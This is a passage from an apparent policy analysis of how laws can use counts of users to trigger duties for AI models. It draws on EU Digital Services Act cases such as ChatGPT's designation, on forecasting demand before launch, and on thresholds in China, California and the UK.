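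The online fashion shop Zalando cited this gap when it challenged its designation as a very large platform. Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and the Act's platform rules cover only the outside sellers' part. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando estimated from the value of outside sellers' sales that about 30 million of these users counted.

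The General Court rejected the estimate in September 2025. It held that anyone exposed to an outside seller's information counts as a user, and A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* notes that the person need not buy anything. Some product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, so Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as exposed, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025).

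The same principle would work for AI products that switch between models. A provider that can't show which model answered which users would have to count every user of the product as a user of every model in it. In the example of the product that passes a tenth of its requests to a larger model, a provider without logs would have to report 10 million users for that model. Providers would therefore have a reason to keep good logs.

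A law on AI models should require companies to report the number of users itself, because a regulator can't tell from a vague phrase whether a model is approaching the threshold. Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024) reported that the messaging service had, by its own count, 41 million EU users in the six months to February 2024. In August, Telegram wrote only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels* quotes a Commission spokesman who asked for a precise figure. In February 2026, the chat service Discord (2026) likewise described its number as "well below 45 million".

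The Commission also tried to check Telegram's claim independently. Mezha's *The EU is checking whether Telegram concealed the number of its European* (2024) reports that it gave the task to its Joint Research Centre, which later published the study by Röttger and colleagues. According to BNN Bloomberg's *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (2024), the traffic-analysis company Similarweb estimated that Telegram had 50.7 million monthly Android users in just seven EU countries. But many of them may have used only private messaging, which the Act's count excludes, so the outside data gave the Commission a reason to ask questions but couldn't establish the number. Such data would be even weaker evidence for AI models, because a company that tracks visits to websites and apps doesn't see the requests that one firm's software sends to another's API.

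Disputes can also outlast the situation they concern. The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, and in October 2026 Peers still listed the company's further appeal as pending. *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that Stripchat was still fighting its designation months after the Commission had revoked it. Providers may replace an AI model before a court decides how many users it had, so the duties should apply while the dispute continues. Under the Digital Services Act, Amazon won a temporary delay of one duty during its challenge, but the Court of Justice overturned that delay.

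The Commission has lost one such case, under the Digital Markets Act, a related competition law. In June 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's method of counting users of Meta's Messenger but annulled its designation of Marketplace, Meta's classified ads service. Meta had changed Marketplace in 2023, and the Commission's way of identifying business users was no longer adequate after that, as Bellissens (2026) explains in *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*.

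The AI Act's criterion of 10,000 registered business users could run into the same difficulty. A freelance translator who uses a personal subscription for paid work might or might not count as a business user, and a company whose staff all use private accounts might not be counted at all. A drafter who counts organisations should define them by something the provider already records, such as a business contract or a tax number, and accept that the count will miss some.

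## Estimate the number of users before deployment

A provider's monthly report can count only people who already use a model. If a law requires a bias test before release, or an incident team that is ready on the first day, the provider has to estimate the number of users beforehand to know whether the duty applies. Heim and Koessler think such an estimate is only sometimes possible before deployment and never before development. Launches since 2022 suggest that companies can estimate well when they add a new model to a product people already use, but badly when they launch a new product.

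### Why demand is hard to predict

People compare a model with its rivals, and a provider learns late how its model will compare. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. The poor reception of GPT-6.2, its latest model, was part of the reason, and a new Google model was gaining market share at the time. Revenue is not a count of users, but OpenAI overestimated demand despite having years of sales data.

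Price, including limits on free use, also affects the number of users. According to Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025), free users could use GPT-5 only up to a limit, after which ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. A provider can change such limits quickly, and may have to if it runs short of computing power. Five days after the launch, The Stack reported that OpenAI was rationing its capacity. OpenAI gave priority to paying ChatGPT users, then to API customers, with room for about 30% growth, and then to free users.

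Some of the demand comes through other companies' products, which the model's developer neither designs nor advertises. 9to5Mac (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that API traffic about doubled in 24 hours when GPT-5 came out, though API traffic measures requests rather than people. One customer with a popular app could add millions of users within weeks. Outside developers can now launch products inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) promises them access to the company's 1.2 billion weekly users, so even an unknown firm may find a very large audience.

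The provider may not have decided how to release the model either. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it gave the model to everyone in the Gemini app, which had 650 million monthly users. Only paying subscribers got it in AI Mode, a chatbot-like part of Google Search. Google held back a stronger version, Deep Think, for more safety testing. Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* also mentions AI Overviews, which appear in search results and had 2 billion monthly users. Depending on the release channel, the same model could have had anywhere from a small group of testers to 2 billion people as its users.

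Before training, the company can't be sure how capable the model will be, what rivals will offer by the time it is ready, or whether it will release the model at all.

### A new model in an existing product

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, when nearly 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025). GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and four other models as the default for signed-in users, according to a company announcement quoted by 9to5Mac. OpenAI could therefore tell from the number of people who had used ChatGPT in July, without predicting demand, that GPT-5 would soon have hundreds of millions of users.

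A provider in this position can work out the number from three figures:

users of the model = users of the product × share who can use the model × share of those who do

For a new default, both shares are close to 1. Large organisations and universities got GPT-5 a week later than other users, but all of ChatGPT's business products had only 5 million paying users, less than 1% of the total. OpenAI also soon let paying customers return to GPT-4o and, as VentureBeat reports, to three other older models. That would have reduced GPT-5's count slightly, but not nearly enough to affect a threshold in the tens of millions.

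The estimate is much less accurate for a model that users have to choose themselves. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, one that works through a problem before it answers, generally had to pick it from a menu. GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically. Altman then said, in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the Plus plan. A forecast for free users based on their use of the old menu would have been less than a seventh of the actual share.

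The table shows how much the estimate depends on the release plan. It assumes a product with 80 million monthly users. The 1% and 7% shares come from Altman's figures, and the other shares are invented.

| Release plan | Share who can use the model | Share of those who do | Users of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default for everyone | 100% | 90% | 72 million |
| Default for paying subscribers only | 5% | 90% | 3.6 million |
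| Option in a menu for everyone | 100% | 1% to 7% | 0.8 to 5.6 million |

If the threshold were 10 million users, only the first plan would bring the model under the law. A provider could therefore announce a release to subscribers, avoid the duties, and make the model the default for everyone a month later. To prevent this, the law should require a new estimate before any change that gives many more people access.

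### How fast an existing audience grows

The number of users a new model inherits also depends on how much the product grows before the release. ChatGPT has the longest record:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 million |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion |
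| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

The 2023 figure is from a speech by Altman, transcribed by Coconote. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives the 2025 figures, and Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* gives the July figure. The last row is OpenAI's total, which may include people who use its other products but not ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may have grown more slowly over the summer than the table suggests. Google's Gemini app grew at a similar pace, from 650 million monthly users to 1 billion in the year to October 2026.

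An analyst who assumed in October 2025 that ChatGPT would keep growing by about 8% a month, as it had since March, would have forecast about 990 million weekly users at the end of December. OpenAI's own target was 1 billion by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). The true figure was probably between 800 and 900 million, which would make the target 11% to 25% too high.

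Companies may set ambitious targets to motivate staff or impress investors, so a missed target is not necessarily a failed forecast. But The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) treats the delay as a sign that even the market leader can fall short of its own forecasts. Forecast errors also grow over longer periods. At the analyst's growth rate of 8% a month, OpenAI would have had about 1.95 billion users by the end of September 2026, over 60% more than its total. Planning, training and testing a model can take a year, so a provider's estimate before development might be off by closer to this amount.

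None of these errors would have mattered for ChatGPT, because even the lowest estimate was far above any plausible threshold. But if a provider has 40 million users and the threshold is 45 million, a 20% error could put the estimate on either side of it.

### Launches without an existing audience

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as what it called a low-key research preview. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached 1 million users, ten times as many, within five days. The bets were informal, but the employees who made them knew about the launch.

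OpenAI employees also had reasons to guess low about how many people would use ChatGPT. Business Insider reports that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, its next model. A forecaster looking for a similar product would also have found a recent failure. Another employee recalled that Meta had taken its own bot, Galactica, offline just before ChatGPT's launch because it produced inaccurate information.

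Even after ChatGPT launched, nobody outside OpenAI could be sure how many users it had. Two months later, outside analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users, while two people with knowledge of the figures told *The New York Times* that it had more than 30 million. Willison trusted the lower figure more because the higher one came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions. The two figures may not cover the same period, but a threshold of 45 million would have fallen between them.

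The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar success after it released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later, its free app topped Apple's US chart of free apps. DeepSeek temporarily limited new registrations, which it blamed on cyberattacks, and in early February it stopped selling API credit because it was short of servers. It doesn't seem to have published a forecast of demand. If it had expected this much, it would probably have arranged more capacity, although US export controls also limited which chips it could buy.

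DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, and other companies, including Microsoft, began offering it within about ten days. Even a perfect forecast of the number of people using DeepSeek's app would have missed those who used R1 through other companies.

### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasters outside the AI companies have tended to guess too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts about AI with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion a year by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

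Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Outsiders' forecasts may also prove too high, such as Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

These errors are small compared with the tenfold error at ChatGPT's launch, but most of the forecasts are for the whole industry or its two largest companies combined. When a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the combined revenue may not change, but each company's revenue does. In 2026 the combined revenue passed the superforecasters' estimate months early, but OpenAI still fell short of its own expectations. A user threshold requires a forecast for one company or even one model, which is harder to make.

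Research on other industries supports the distinction between GPT-5 and ChatGPT's first version. In a survey published in 2002, the marketing researcher Kenneth Kahn asked companies how accurate their sales forecasts for new products had been. They reported much higher accuracy for improvements to existing products than for products that were new to the world. The companies judged their own forecasts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

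AI could give regulators an inexpensive second estimate of the number of users. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, and an estimate before release is conditional because it depends on which model the company puts into which app, and at what price. The company will choose only one release plan, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. The regulator would also have to give the AI forecaster confidential details of the launch.

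### Four ways to write an estimate into law

A drafter can base the estimate on the provider's existing audience, require a forecast, limit the early release, or presume wide use for certain release channels. The table applies each method to three launches, with a threshold of 10 million users.

| Method | ChatGPT, 2022 | GPT-5, 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 and app, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing audience | Missed | Covered | Probably missed |
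| Provider's forecast | Missed | Covered | Probably missed |
| Limit on early users | Growth stops at the limit | Release waits until OpenAI has met the duties | App stops at the limit, but the weights still spread |
| Presumption for certain channels | Missed | Covered | Covered only if the law lists open weights |

The easiest method is to count all of a product's existing users as users of the new model going into it. The provider can look up the figure, and the regulator may already have it from monthly reports. But this method doesn't work for a new provider, which has no existing users. It also overestimates the users of a model that powers a rarely used feature, so the law should let the provider show that only some of the product's users will use the model. A company could also get a low estimate by launching the model in a new app with no users and moving its existing customers there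 later.

A forecast can cover more cases, but the law should require a range, because a single number doesn't show how unsure the provider is. Suppose a new company's best guess is 1 million users, with a 90% chance that the number will fall between 100,000 and 10 million. With a threshold of 10 million, the company is exempt if the law uses the best guess, but has to prepare if the law uses the top of the range, even though only about one in 20 such launches would pass 10 million. Using the top of the range may be acceptable for a simple duty, such as naming a contact for the regulator, but it is hard to justify for months of testing.

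Forecasts can also be wrong or dishonest. In November 2022, OpenAI could have made an honest forecast with a range that stopped at 100,000 users and been wrong. A company that wants to avoid duties has a reason to guess low, but it has a reason to guess high when it talks to investors. The law could require providers to hand over the forecasts they used to raise money or order computing power, where a low guess would have hurt them. One bad forecast proves little, since one result in ten should fall outside an honest 90% range. If ten results out of 20 fall outside, the regulator has good grounds to stop trusting the provider's forecasts, but a newcomer has no such record to check.

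A limit on early users would remove the need to predict demand. For example, a provider could open its service to at most 1 million people until it had met the duties that apply from 10 million users. Companies already use invitations and waiting lists, and DeepSeek's restriction on registrations shows that a provider can slow growth at short notice. A waiting list would also give a rough first measure of demand, although some people join out of curiosity and never use the service.

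The limit is easy to apply to an app with registration but weak for an API, because a thousand customers could serve 50 million people unless each of them has to respect a limit too. It is useless for open weights, because the developer can't stop anyone from sharing a copy. The limit would also favour established companies. A large provider that had already met the duties could release its next model to everyone at once, while a newcomer with a sudden success would have to turn people away. ChatGPT would have reached a limit of 1 million users within five days of its launch in 2022.

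Finally, the law can presume that a model will be widely used based on how its provider releases it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* is compatible with this, because it allows thresholds to take into account how a model "will be placed on the market" and how many users it "may affect". A law could presume wide use for any model that becomes the default in a search engine, a phone's operating system or an app with more than 10 million users, unless the provider proves otherwise.

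Such a list can include only channels that lawmakers have thought of. In 2022 it would probably not have included a research preview on a new website. Adding open weights to the list would have covered R1, but also a vast number of models that very few people download.

For established products, the size of the existing audience is an accurate enough estimate to trigger duties before release. For a newcomer that runs its own service, limiting the number of early users is safer than relying on a forecast, provided the limit is high enough for the company to earn money while it prepares. Neither method works for open-weight models, so any duties before their release need a trigger other than the number of users.

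## Set the threshold and the date on which duties begin

A law that counts users needs a threshold and a date on which its duties begin. These decisions belong together, because a popular service can keep growing for months between crossing the threshold and having to comply. For example, ChatGPT's search function probably passed the threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act in early 2025, but the resulting duties begin around January 1, 2027.

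### Why the EU chose 45 million users

The Act's threshold, an average of 45 million monthly users, is about a tenth of the EU's population. Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the European Commission to reset the number to 10% of the population if the population changes by at least 5%, or about 22 million people, from its 2020 level. The European Commission's *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) reports that the population had grown by only 2.7 million by October 2025.

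The Act's preamble justifies the threshold by the effect that very large services have on society as a whole. A share of the population suits that purpose, but a share of the whole EU's population can miss a service used heavily in only one country. A chatbot used by everyone in Portugal and nobody elsewhere would have less than a quarter of the required number of users. A drafter worried about elections could add a second threshold of 10% of any one country's population.

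In November 2025, the European Commission concluded that 45 million users was the right threshold. Its main evidence was that it had formally designated more services than expected, and more kinds of them, as subject to the strictest rules, from app stores to pornography sites. It didn't compare the harm from services just above the threshold with that from services just below. The evidence therefore suggests that the threshold covers large services of many kinds, but it would support a threshold of 30 or 60 million about as well.

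Cost is a better argument for a high threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites two estimates of what compliance costs one large platform: $150 million, from a research centre of CCIA, a trade group for tech companies, and €260 million a year, from the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. At the higher figure, a service with 45 million users would pay a little under €6 per user each year, and a service with 1 million users would pay €260 per user. A small service would probably spend less in total, but the cost of an independent audit doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users.

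### Twenty-three months from threshold to duty

Search engines must publish their average number of monthly EU users at least every six months, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. OpenAI has published these figures for ChatGPT search:

| Six months ending | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
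| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* took the first figure from an archived copy of OpenAI's page, and Search Engine Land quoted the second. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reports that the third appeared on October 22, 2025. Brandstätter's (2026) *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* reports that the fourth appeared on April 27, 2026, so it presumably covers the six months to the end of March. The last comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

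OpenAI doesn't publish figures for single months, but the averages allow a rough estimate of when monthly use passed 45 million. The average was 41.3 million for a period centred on New Year 2025 and 120.4 million for a period centred on the end of June. If use grew steadily between those two points, it passed 45 million in January or February 2025. Counting from February, the delay has three parts:

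| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and publishing an average above 45 million | February 2025 | October 22, 2025 | About 9 months |
| Deciding whether to designate ChatGPT | October 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | About 10 months |
| Preparing to comply | August 31, 2026 | About January 1, 2027 | 4 months |

The total is about 23 months, during which the number of users roughly quadrupled.

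The Commission can decide much faster. The online shop Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. At that speed, it would have designated ChatGPT in December 2025. The Commission probably spent most of the other eight months deciding what kind of service ChatGPT legally is. US opposition may also have contributed to the delay. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* describes pressure from Washington over the EU's regulation of American tech companies.

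Penalties take even longer. The Commission designated the online marketplace Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first fine would come in August 2028, about three and a half years after ChatGPT search passed 45 million users.

### A search engine, a platform or neither

The Act reserves its strictest duties for online platforms and online search engines. An online platform spreads content that its users supply, as Reddit does. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can search the web, but when it answers from what its model learned in training, it neither spreads users' content nor searches websites. PYMNTS points out that lawmakers largely drafted the Act before chatbots were widely used, and that its definitions do not clearly cover language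 models.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued before the decision that ChatGPT was a hybrid of search engine and platform. In their view, it acts as a search engine when it looks things up online, even though it returns a written answer instead of a list of links. They cited an estimate that it searched the web for 46% of queries. They saw features of a platform in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can set up and share. They also cited a recital of the EU AI Act, according to which chatbots that search the web may count as search engines.

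Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it doesn't search, because it still meets people's need for information. This is less convincing, since an encyclopaedia meets the same need without searching all websites. By their own figure, more than half of the queries involved no web search. Barata, a legal expert, raised the same difficulty in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, warning that only some features of ChatGPT are search in the strict sense.

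The platform category also had a drawback. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), platform law generally protects companies from liability for content their users upload. Treating a chatbot as a platform would have implied that its answers were someone else's content, and might have given OpenAI the same protection.

The Commission had planned to decide by early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight*. TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* reports that in April its spokesman still said it would classify language models case by case. The delay is harder to understand because the Commission and OpenAI had both treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act's lighter rules since 2024, which is why OpenAI was publishing user numbers (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026,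 *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but it remains unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In Stan's example of a local election, the Act should apply when a user asks for the candidates' names, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine are more optimistic that the duties cover chat, because the designation decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions and OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function.

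The published figures cover only people who used search, so they don't settle the matter. The provider of a chatbot with 200 million EU users and no web search would report no users under this part of the Act. But concerns about bias and bad advice apply to that chatbot just as much, and perhaps more, because its users get no links to check.

The category can also bring a chatbot under the rules because of the service it is built into. X, formerly Twitter, has been under the strictest rules since 2023 because of its social network. The Commission was therefore able to open an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X, in January 2026 without first counting Grok's users. It could not have done so for a similar chatbot from a company without a social network. A new law can avoid both problems by making services that generate answers with AI a separate category and counting everyone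 who uses them.

### What OpenAI has to do from January

OpenAI must look for systemic risks in the design and use of ChatGPT and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission lists illegal content, harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being, and effects on fundamental rights, elections and public security. The case for using a user count as a trigger is strongest for several of these harms.

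Other duties let outsiders check the company's work. The European Commission's *DSA* page lists a yearly independent audit, a compliance team, a public archive of advertisements and access to data for approved researchers. The archive matters because ChatGPT began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue, or about $3 billion at OpenAI's current revenue.

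The most useful duty for AI applies to new features. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that a designated service must assess the risks before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The 23-month delay therefore happens only once. If OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT in 2027 and the change is important enough, it must assess the risks before the release, however few people have used the model by then.

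### How much averaging adds to the delay

The Act's six-month average adds to the delay when a service grows fast. Suppose a new service gains 20 million EU users every month and publishes its first average as soon as it has six months of data. Suppose also that the regulator takes two months to decide, as it did for Shein.

| Month | Event | Users that month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Monthly use passes 45 million | 60 million |
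| 6 | First six-month average, 70 million | 120 million |
| 8 | Designation | 160 million |
| 12 | Duties begin | 240 million |

By the time the duties begin, the service reaches more than half of the EU's population. The delay after month 3 is nine months, and averaging causes three of them. If the six-monthly reporting date falls in month 5, before the service has six months of data, its first average might not appear until month 11, and its duties would begin in month 17.

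A drafter could replace the average with a rule that a service crosses the threshold after two consecutive months above 45 million users. The service in the table would cross in month 4. A service that normally has 30 million users and reaches 60 million for one month would not cross the threshold, just as it would not under a six-month average. Monthly reporting, which Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models, would make this rule workable.

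This saves two months. ChatGPT's case suggests that a deadline for the regulator's decision would save more time. The law could also let duties begin automatically when the published figure passes the threshold, and leave the regulator to correct mistakes afterwards. A company could then decide the law doesn't apply to it, so automatic duties work best where the category is clear and the company has to publish its count.

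Another way to deal with delay is to set the threshold below the size at which lawmakers want the duties to be in place. If a service grows by the same factor G every six months, and the whole process takes D months, then:

threshold = target size ÷ G^(D/6)

With a target of 45 million users and a delay of nine months, as in the table, the right threshold depends on how fast the service grows. ChatGPT search grew by a factor of 2.9 between the six months to March 2025 and the six months to September 2025. At that rate, the threshold would have to be about 9 million. Over the following half-year it grew by a factor of 1.3, which gives a threshold of about 30 million. The lower threshold would also cover many services that never reach 45 million. Shortening the process is therefore better than lowering the threshold, at least when the duties are expensive.

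### Lower thresholds in China and California

China uses a much lower threshold for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the rules, which five Chinese authorities published on April 10, 2026, and which took effect on July 15. A provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

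A service meets the threshold by reaching either number. If more than a tenth of its registered users are active each month, it reaches 100,000 active users first. If fewer are, because people leave soon after signing up, it reaches 1 million registered users first. A drafter who wants to measure current exposure would drop the registered figure, but that figure makes it harder for a provider to avoid the duty by defining "active" narrowly.

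Assessing a service twice solves much of the problem of estimating users before release. The first assessment applies to every provider, so none needs to forecast demand. The second can use evidence that didn't exist at launch. According to Latham & Watkins, an assessment must cover the number of users, how long they spend on the service, their ages, and how the provider recognises and handles users in extreme situations. A provider will know much more about these after 100,000 people have used the service for a month.

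The rules also have weaknesses. Growth from 100,000 users to 100 million does not by itself require a new assessment, although significant technical changes and certain security risks do. A drafter could require one at every tenfold increase in users. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has harmed people's life or health. Other sanctions are stronger, since the authorities can suspend new registrations and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before listing it.

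As in the EU, a service has to fall into the right category before its number of users matters. The Chinese rules exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, provided they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Many people confide in general chatbots that their makers market as assistants. A provider could argue that its chatbot is outside the rules even if 100,000 people use it as a companion every month.

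California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to companies that make a generative AI system with more than 1 million monthly visitors or users available to the public in the state. They must offer a free tool that detects images, video and audio made with their system, put hidden markers in such content, and let users add a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Act was due to take effect in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it until August 2, 2026.

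The Californian threshold is simpler than the EU's, but also vaguer. The definition gives no period for averaging and doesn't specify whether the million users must be in California. A French image generator with 1.2 million users, of whom 5,000 are in California, is covered only if users elsewhere count. Location makes no difference for a service with 10 million users worldwide if more than a million of them are in California. The 2025 amendment is more precise about large online platforms, which come under the Act from 2027 if they had more than 2 million unique monthly users during the preceding 12 months.

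| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 million average monthly users | 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users | More than 1 million monthly visitors or users |
| What starts the duties | A decision by the Commission, plus four months | Launch, and again on reaching the threshold | Having more users than the threshold |
| Main duties | Risk assessment and reduction, audits, access to data | Safety assessment and report | Detection tool and labels |

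The EU's threshold is 450 times as high as China's figure for active users. The cost of the duties partly justifies the difference. A company with 100,000 users can afford a safety report, and one with a million can afford hidden markers, but either might be unable to afford a yearly outside audit of every major risk. This fits Heim and Koessler's advice that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. One law could use all three levels, requiring a report at 100,000 users, hidden markers at 1 million and audits in the tens of millions.

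### Collect the figures before fixing the number

None of these numbers came from data on how many people use each AI model. Röttger and colleagues propose that providers with thousands of users submit monthly reports, which would give the regulator such data before it sets an exact threshold. They expect the threshold to be in the millions of users.

Suppose that six months of reports produced the following picture. The figures are invented.

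| Threshold | Models above it | Share of all reported use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million users | 60 | 97% |
| 5 million users | 22 | 90% |
| 10 million users | 12 | 82% |
| 45 million users | 4 | 60% |

A regulator with enough staff to supervise about 20 models would choose a threshold of about 5 million users. Lowering it to 1 million would nearly triple the work and cover only seven percentage points more of total use. Without the reports, the regulator could easily pick 45 million because another law uses that number, which would leave out 40% of use.

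The data would show how much use each threshold covers, but not how much harm. The 38 models with between 1 million and 5 million users might fail far more often than the more popular ones. The regulator could test a sample of them before exempting them.

Calibration also gives companies time to lobby. Once user counts are known, a provider with 5.2 million users will have a strong reason to argue for a threshold of 6 million. The regulator can guard against this by announcing its method before providers report their user counts, such as choosing the highest threshold that still covers 90% of reported use.

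The large gap between the reporting level and the threshold also gives the regulator time to notice a growing service and warn its provider. If reporting starts at 10,000 users and duties at 5 million, a service that doubles every month takes about nine months to go from one to the other. If a service grew as fast as ChatGPT did at its launch, the regulator would have almost no time to act.

### When the duties end

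A threshold also needs a rule for services that shrink. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must end a designation once a service's six-month average of monthly users has stayed below 45 million for a full year, and the duties stop four months after that decision. Suppose a service falls from 60 million monthly users to 30 million and stays there. Its average is still 45 million in the third month and drops to 40 million in the fourth. The one-year period starts only then, so with the further four months, the duties end about 20 months after the fall.

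The slow exit stops services from repeatedly gaining and losing their duties. Roblox, a gaming platform designated on the same day as ChatGPT, reported 46.6 million users, so a drop of 4% would take it below the threshold. If the duties ended at once, Roblox could dismiss its auditors in one half-year and have to hire them again in the next. A law could get a similar effect with a shorter wait by using two thresholds, so that duties begin at 45 million users and end after three months below 40 million.

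Leaving the strictest tier doesn't end enforcement. So far one service, Stripchat, has left. The European Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025. The Commission opened proceedings against the site the same day and issued preliminary findings in March 2026, according to its list of designated services.

Deciding when duties end is more complicated if a law counts the users of a model. Providers replace their models often, and the old model's users may move to its successor within a day. Without a special rule, the duties would apply to the old model for more than a year after nearly all its users had left, while the new model's user count would start from zero. The law could transfer the duties to whichever model the users move to. Duties about withdrawal should still apply to the old model until the last businesses that depend on it have moved.

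### Small services and the British Online Safety Act

Any threshold leaves out services below it, and British lawmakers have argued for years about whether that is acceptable. The Online Safety Act of 2023 gives every service within its scope some basic duties, such as dealing with illegal content and protecting children. The largest social networks and similar services, called Category 1, have further duties, such as giving adults tools to avoid content that encourages suicide and applying their own terms of service consistently.

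While the bill was in the House of Lords, Baroness Morgan led a successful campaign to change it so that a service could enter Category 1 because of its functions alone, even if it had few users. The government's 2025 regulations still required a large number of users. A service must have a system that recommends content and more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million if its users can also share other people's posts. Seven million is about a tenth of the UK population, the same share that the EU uses for its threshold.

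Charities including Samaritans and the Molly Rose Foundation objected that this left out small forums that promote suicide. The government had followed the advice of Ofcom, the regulator. The Act required ministers to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads, and it spreads most widely on large services. Ministers also pointed out that small forums still had the basic duties. In April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation under the Act into a suicide forum that the BBC had linked to at least 50 deaths in the UK.

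That investigation partly supports the government's position, because Ofcom could act without Category 1. The extra duties might also do little good on such a forum, because people who join it to read about suicide are unlikely to switch on a filter that hides the subject. But the critics have a point, because a regulator that must audit the largest services every year may have few staff left for a forum with a few thousand members, unless the law or the regulator sets some aside. Ofcom set staff aside by creating a team for small but risky services.

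The threshold also drew a complaint that it was too broad. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went to court because the rule for services with more than 7 million users might put Wikipedia in Category 1. It argued that the Category 1 duty on verifying users' identities could endanger volunteers who edit under false names. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but left room for a new one if Ofcom applied the rules in a way that kept Wikipedia from operating.

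An AI companion for people in despair could be as dangerous as a suicide forum with the same number of members. If it had 50,000 monthly users and few inactive accounts, it would fall below the user thresholds in the EU, China and California. Of the three laws, only China's would require its maker to assess its safety, because that assessment is due before the service has any users.

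## Combine the user count with other triggers

A user count misses dangerous models with few users, so a drafter may want to pair it with another trigger, such as training compute. The law can impose every duty on models that meet either trigger, impose duties only on models that meet both, or attach separate duties to each trigger.

### What each combination covers

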